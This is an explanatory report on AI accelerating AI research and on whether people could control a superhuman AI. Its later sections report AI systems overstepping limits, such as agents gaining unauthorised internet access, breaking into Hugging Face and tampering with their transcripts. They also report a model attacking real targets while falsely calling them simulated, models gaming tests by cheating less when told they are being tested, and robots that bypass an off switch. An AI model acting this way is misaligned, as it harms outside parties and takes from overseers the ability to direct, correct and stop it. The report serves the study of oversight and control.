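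Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens each round of improvement, so the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally levels off near a ceiling. He warns that progress wouldn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. Research running ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

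### Training runs

The most obvious limit on how quickly one generation of AI can follow another is the training run, which can take three months or more for a leading model. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario, the third doubling of software quality would take 2.6 months, less than a long training run, and the ninth would take about two weeks. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to shorten their training runs, get several doublings from each one, or improve models without retraining them from scratch.

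So far, training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months don't pay, because a developer that started later could use better algorithms and chips. If algorithms improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold a year, the best length for a run that must finish by a given date is

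1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years, or about 8.6 months.

The same formula suggests that training runs would become shorter in an explosion. If the growth rate of algorithmic progress were ten times as high, a run of more than about a month would not be worthwhile. Developers would therefore have a reason to shorten their runs, but a one-month run uses less compute than a longer run on the same chips, so they would lose some of the gain from scale.

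Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the feedback loop. Suppose software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can halve training time by using one more software doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. With Chan and colleagues' values, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings, and adding one more makes acceleration take nearly 40 per cent longer.

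The same research note includes a simulation, which Forethought describes as rough, that shows a longer delay. In one version, software reaches the model's infinite limit in 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, or 10 months if that run lasts 30 days. The delays are longer because the simulation starts with full automation and a long training run, while the simpler calculation assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. Retraining would therefore delay progress most if AI took over research suddenly.

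Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, make it cheaper to use, or give it better tools. These changes can arrive much sooner than a new model. Ord notes that a system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Nobody knows how much progress developers could make this way between full training runs.

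### How high the ceiling is

Physical limits will stop the acceleration eventually, but how soon they start to slow it depends on how high they are. A standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K shows why the height matters:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

If the ceiling is only twice the present level of ability, growth is already half as fast as it would be without a ceiling. If the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, growth will still be at 90 per cent of the unlimited rate after ability has increased a hundredfold. Growth stops in both cases, but they call for very different preparations in the early stages.

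Ord lists several possible ceilings, some of them very high. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict every chaotic system. Its energy would also be limited, since the solar system has only one star. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power. Because human-level intelligence can run on so little power, the energy supply is unlikely to put the ceiling near human level.

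Silicon chips and neural networks may stop improving well before they reach the limits set by physics, and progress would then stall until a different technology was available. A lack of training data could keep a system below human level in some fields even as it far exceeded people in others. Machines have already surpassed the best people in chess and some areas of mathematics, so the limit in those fields is clearly above human level, but there is no comparable evidence for open-ended research.

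The loop could also stall because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. For example, a system that is excellent at speeding up programs but poor at finding new ideas might perfect its own design but never discover a better one. Ord therefore doubts that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. Some might stall only a little above the best human researchers, and others far beyond them.

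## How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and what forecasters expect

The evaluation nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 investigating whether the feedback loop had begun to speed up the company's research. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyse data.

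METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Uncertainty |
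|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, October 2026 | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 times | 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when models from all developers count | 1.4 times | – |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. But the ratio depends on where the analyst places the break between the old trend and the new one. In April 2026, Anthropic made a similar comparison for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It got 1.9 times the old pace with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times with the break at Opus 4.6, which was only two months older than Mythos Preview.

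Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Including Anthropic's newer internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR gave two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving, which would make the later acceleration look too large and mean that much of the apparent doubling was Anthropic catching up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's trend is the better guide.

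### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

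Progress has accelerated this much before without AI doing the research. In 2024, the best models' yearly gain on Epoch AI's public index rose from about 8 points to about 15, when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. New training methods can produce a burst of progress while developers scale them up from a small base, but the burst ends once the methods become expensive.

The public can't check METR's attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain how to put it together.

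### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

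In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold already.

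On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. The announcement is therefore weak support for METR's estimate of how much progress had already accelerated.

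### Code written and research done

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (approved and added to its codebase). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research. An AI system may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and engineers ask for tools and tests they would never have bothered to write by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But no company would have had an engineer spend four years on that job, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's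 usual work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even if every line were as useful as before, researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results. Suppose that code and all other work contribute equally to a researcher's output, in the formula

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If AI helps only with code, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If the new code needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles.

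The result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. The next table uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. It assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now divide their time as productively as possible.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
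|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers with fast coding tools spend less time coding and more on whatever is holding them up. Coding must therefore have become far more than eight times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount. A record of how Anthropic's researchers spend their days would help show which row is right.

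### What workers report and what tests find

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little useful evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a separate METR (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

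People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a later attempt to repeat the measurement, many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably biased the measured speed-up downwards, since the people who gain most from AI were the most likely to refuse. It also believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

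Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

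Anthropic has less evidence that Claude can choose research directions well. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, a score above 50 per cent doesn't show that a model has better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though the judge was also an AI system.

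### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by a factor of much more than two.

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and better software, and AI is speeding up only the software. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.
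2. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that AI has not increased the compute. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more labour to maintain it, so she raises the estimate to about ten.

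Ten times the labour here means that every researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and wait for one another. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October produced estimates as high as twelve times, but METR gave them little weight because people had answered without much thought.

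The first two steps are sensitive to their inputs. The table assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed if labour and compute count equally | Labour needed if compute counts for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
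| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

If AI caused only 80 per cent of a doubling, the estimate of nine in the middle row falls to about seven. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute, and its 27-fold estimate is more than twice the highest figure from Anthropic's staff. Either compute matters less than Ho and Whitfill think, or something besides AI-assisted labour caused part of the acceleration.

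The code figures point to a smaller effect. Under Cotra's second assumption, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is close to METR's figure for all developers and well below two. To raise researchers' output tenfold with eight times as much code, AI would have to multiply the rest of their work by 12.5. That work includes choosing what to try, which is where Anthropic finds Claude weakest.

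Some of this difference may be real growth, since the code figures come from the second quarter, Cotra's estimate describes the autumn, and Anthropic's internal models improved in between. But the tenfold gain in labour depends on a chain of assumptions. The eightfold increase in code was counted directly, though the amount of code is only loosely related to research. A figure between three and ten fits both better than three or ten does.

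### Self-sustaining acceleration

Progress can speed up once and then hold steady at the faster rate. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index and now gain 29, they could keep gaining 29 every year.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. In a note for METR, two of them explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers apply it to any feedback and others only to AI development that needs no people.

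They roughly estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9 per cent, which compounds to about 2.4 times over ten points. Self-sustaining acceleration requires 15 per cent per point, or about four times over ten points, because researchers would need that much just to keep up the same pace as ideas got harder to find. More staff and compute would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.7. A company can therefore move at twice its old speed, with AI responsible for most of the increase, and still need new people and chips to maintain that speed.

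METR's assessment does not settle whether the feedback has since crossed the threshold. Answering that requires knowing how much each further gain in capability adds to research, which the two economists call the most uncertain relationship in their model. They list several ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data or compute and AI skills that help only with particular algorithms. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

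### Forecasts of the step beyond human level

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how soon superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, which is the interval that matters for Good's claim. The experts were asked to assume that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most jobs within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years.

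AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and found a similar median probability, 10 per cent, that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of human-level AI. Most of the experts thus expected superhuman AI to follow, but few expected it to follow immediately. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

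*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, starts from a narrower milestone, a "superhuman coder" that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineers. Its *Takeoff Forecast* supposes that the system arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would take to reach it and how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people ten years would take about five months if research ran at 25 times its normal speed. Using this method, they expected superintelligence roughly a year after the superhuman coder.

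That year is much shorter than the surveys' thirty, partly because *AI 2027* has AI doing the research. It is shorter even though AI would have further to go, since the year begins with a superhuman coder, which may still be worse than people at many other jobs. The authors later postponed their date for fully automated coding by several years, mainly because they had come to expect less help from AI before that point. METR has now measured that kind of help, and Mowshowitz considers the result several months ahead of the original scenario.

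Other forecasters expect automated research soon. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that within a year or two a model, though perhaps not a leading one, might train its successor from start to finish. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation would plausibly be nearly complete by the end of that year. Cotra goes furthest, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Compounding is close to self-sustaining acceleration, so anyone who doubts that this has begun has reason to expect superintelligence to take longer.

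In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of predictions about AI and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

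Specialists in AI's effect on research made similar errors. *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was making research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised the forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to considerably faster progress.

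This record is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines more seriously, but it covers only revenue, test scores and the help AI gives human researchers. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of how long superhuman AI takes to follow human-level AI. The tests that might give early warning are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

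## Whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves

Good's fifth claim is that people can still control the result, and he relied on a docile machine to tell them how. Controlling a particular AI system means being able to direct, correct and stop it. People can direct it if it pursues the aims they give it, within the limits they set. They can correct it if they can find and fix faults in its behaviour. They can stop it if it halts when they decide it should.

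People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system to run its intensive-care wards might direct and correct that system every day but be unable to switch it off without endangering patients.

OpenAI had a different mix of failures on 20 September 2026, when a research model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI had failed to keep the model within its limits but could still stop it, though slowly. It could correct the fault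 only by abandoning that model and planning a new training run.

### Reasons to avoid being switched off

A machine could resist shutdown without fearing death. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone will switch it off first. It will get 8 points on average if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. A weak robot might still leave the switch alone because people would catch it tampering, but that reason weakens as the robot becomes more capable.

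Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot with a different aim. It tries to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what she wants. It has three options:

1. It acts at once and bypasses her.
2. It proposes the action and waits, and she either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth 10 points to the human if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and the robot puts the chance that she wants it at 70 per cent. Acting at once is worth

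0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 points by waiting, because her choice gives it information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse, and is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

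Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 only if e is below about 46 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's confidence that she wants the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
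|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 0% |

If the human errs a tenth of the time, the robot accepts the off switch in the first two rows and bypasses it in the last two. The paper uses a less harmful kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. Sometimes the robot is right to bypass the switch, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler could turn it off.

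A superhuman machine would be more likely than a weaker one to resemble the cases in the bottom rows, because it would probably predict people's wishes better and would notice more of their mistakes. People would lose little when it bypassed them if its confidence were justified, but if it had misunderstood them, they would be unable to switch it off when they needed to. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the mathematics and also finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that person to be irrational.

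Designers could make the robot less certain, but a robot that is too uncertain is of little use, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. The game also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, use them to find out what the human wants, and then decide whether to switch itself off.

The largest assumption is that the robot already aims at the human's good. Developers don't know how to guarantee that for a language model. They reinforce behaviour that scores well, and a model can score well while aiming at something else. The game therefore shows how the right aim could make a machine accept correction, but not how to give a machine that aim.

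### A proof about every possible program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no method of containment can work in principle. They based their argument, which a journal published in 2021, on the halting problem. Turing had proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

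Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could tell whether any given program would harm people. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any program and its input.
2. Write a new program that first runs the old one and, if the old one finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful only if the old one finishes.
4. By checking the new program for harm, the checker would reveal whether the old one finishes. It could do this for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

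The proof is sound, but developers don't need a perfect checker. They could use one that sometimes returns "not sure", and refuse to run any program it can't confirm is harmless. They would block many harmless programs but never run a harmful one. They can also write programs that are easy to check. For example, there is no general way to tell whether a program will finish, but one with a built-in limit of a million steps will.

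Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its behaviour fits human values. But they argue that people can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from parts whose properties have already been proved. They would also require every such system to halt after a finite number of steps.

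Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this approach. Engineers already prove programs correct in fields such as train scheduling, but only for restricted programs and inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because to work on epidemics or poverty it would need to run any kind of program and take in the state of the world. This objection applies better to present AI than the theorem does, because developers don't assemble language models from proven parts and have no mathematical definition of harm to check them against.

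They also concede that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. Computability theory rules out certainty about arbitrary machines but leaves open whether people could make a particular machine safe enough to use. They would have to show that it was safe enough through design and testing.

### Weaker overseers

People often govern others who know more than they do. Shareholders employ managers who understand the business better, and patients choose surgeons whose work they couldn't do. Economists call the difficulty of getting such agents to act in one's interest the principal–agent problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an AI's reward to an employment contract, since neither can list the right behaviour for every situation. But a superhuman machine would exceed human abilities by more than any manager exceeds those of the shareholders.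 A shareholder who distrusts a manager can also ask a rival expert, while a second opinion on a machine's work is less useful if it comes from a copy of the same model.

Overseers also benefit when checking is easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The advantage shrinks for open-ended work. To judge a plan for a better AI system, a researcher may need to understand nearly as much as the planner. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret".

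AI systems could help close this gap by checking one another. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well a weaker language model can oversee a stronger one. The models played four games in which one model, the guard, tries to see through or contain an opponent. The researchers rated the models' skill in each role on the Elo scale and took their general ability from a public chatbot ranking that uses the same scale. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable than the guard, a difference that would make the stronger player a ten-to-one favourite in chess.

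| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is arguing for the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. Success generally falls further as the gap in capability widens.

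Other results in the study are more hopeful. In Debate and Wargames, more capable guards did better while more capable opponents hardly improved. In Mafia both improved, but the guards gained more. In Backdoor Code, however, opponents gained more from extra ability than guards did. Even there, the stronger models were better at writing working backdoors but not at hiding them.

The estimates already allow for what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose that a game favours the guard by 400 points when both players are equally able, and the final opponent is 400 points more able than the first guard. If skill at the game rises in step with general ability, the guard's chances are:

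- 50 per cent in a single step, because the two advantages cancel out;
- 76 per cent at each of two steps, so 58 per cent overall;
- 82 per cent at each of three steps, so 56 per cent overall.

Smaller steps are easier, but every one must succeed, so adding more of them eventually lowers the overall chance of success. If the game gave the guard no advantage, a single step would succeed 9 per cent of the time, while two smaller steps would both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

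By the same arithmetic, a long series of AI generations is dangerous. If each handover had an independent 10 per cent chance of permanent failure, the chance of keeping control through nine of them would be 39 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of failure at each handover, it would be 91 per cent. An intelligence explosion would compress those handovers into months, leaving less time to make each one safe.

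These were simple games between models instructed to play the opponent. A real system might be harder to catch, and failures at different steps might be linked. The figures better support the claim that oversight depends on task design than any estimate of how likely people are to lose control.

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment was an attempt to improve this kind of oversight. Claude agents did much better than two human researchers at weak-to-strong research, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's answers. Their success suggests that AI could speed up the search for methods of oversight, at least where researchers can score the results. But a strong model could learn well from a flawed teacher without being honest with it.

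Developers can combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers that include isolated environments, alignment tests and monitoring. If three independent safeguards each missed one problem in ten, together they would miss only one in a thousand. But most of that benefit would be lost if a capable system found a weakness common to all of them.

### Incidents in 2026

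The most serious known failure took place at OpenAI in July. The company had set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. The incident was a failure of direction, but the tampering also threatened correction, since investigators need accurate records to find out what went wrong.

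Anthropic's models reached real systems too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

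Anthropic assessed earlier incidents and found that the models had never strayed from the exercises they were trying to solve, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal anything. In some cases they had tried to stop the task. This is less alarming than what OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

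The institute's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. The researchers repeated the situation in simulation, and the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. It is hard to direct a model by giving it better information if it already knows an action is harmful and still finds an excuse for it.

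Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents are good evidence that capable agents will cross limits to finish a task, but poor evidence that AI systems want power, because most of the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. Their frequency is harder to judge, because the nine runs in 43 come from tests that asked for hacking and had the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The rate in everyday use should be far lower.

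### Models that recognise a test

Developers decide how far to trust a system partly by testing it, and testing works only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally, so Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the suspicion had influenced a real choice. It found them in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction.

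A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an extra line told it that the environment was a test of agents' behaviour. A tester who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task.

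Developers also use other AI systems to monitor agents and block harmful actions. These monitors read an agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 falsely claimed in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, and a monitor that believed this would have let the attack go ahead.

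### Thirty-five seconds

Engineers have worked more directly on stopping a machine than on the other two abilities. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself.

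The 35 seconds start at the decision, so the harm a model does before then depends on how soon somebody notices. In the September incident, the alert and the acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes. With a working halt system, the run could have ended within about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. But in that time, 1,200 agents, the number in the Hugging Face incident, would together do about 380 hours of work.

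A halt system also depends on the model staying on hardware its developer controls. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain. Even a fast switch would not stop a system that had escaped the developer's hardware.

### When AI systems build their successors

If AI takes over AI research, people will have fewer opportunities to notice a fault. Roughly 10,000 people work at the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's hardware might support 20 million artificial researchers. If all of those people spent an eight-hour day watching the artificial researchers, each one would get about 14 seconds of attention. At the lowest of the earlier estimates, 57,000 artificial researchers, each would get about 84 minutes. People could therefore supervise them closely at the bottom of the range but not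 in the middle.

Piper argues that the companies are planning to supervise AI systems at a distance. People would read AI-written reports on AI-run experiments, and new reports would arrive before anyone had finished the old ones. They could ask other AI systems to summarise or check the reports, but they would then need to know whether those systems were reliable.

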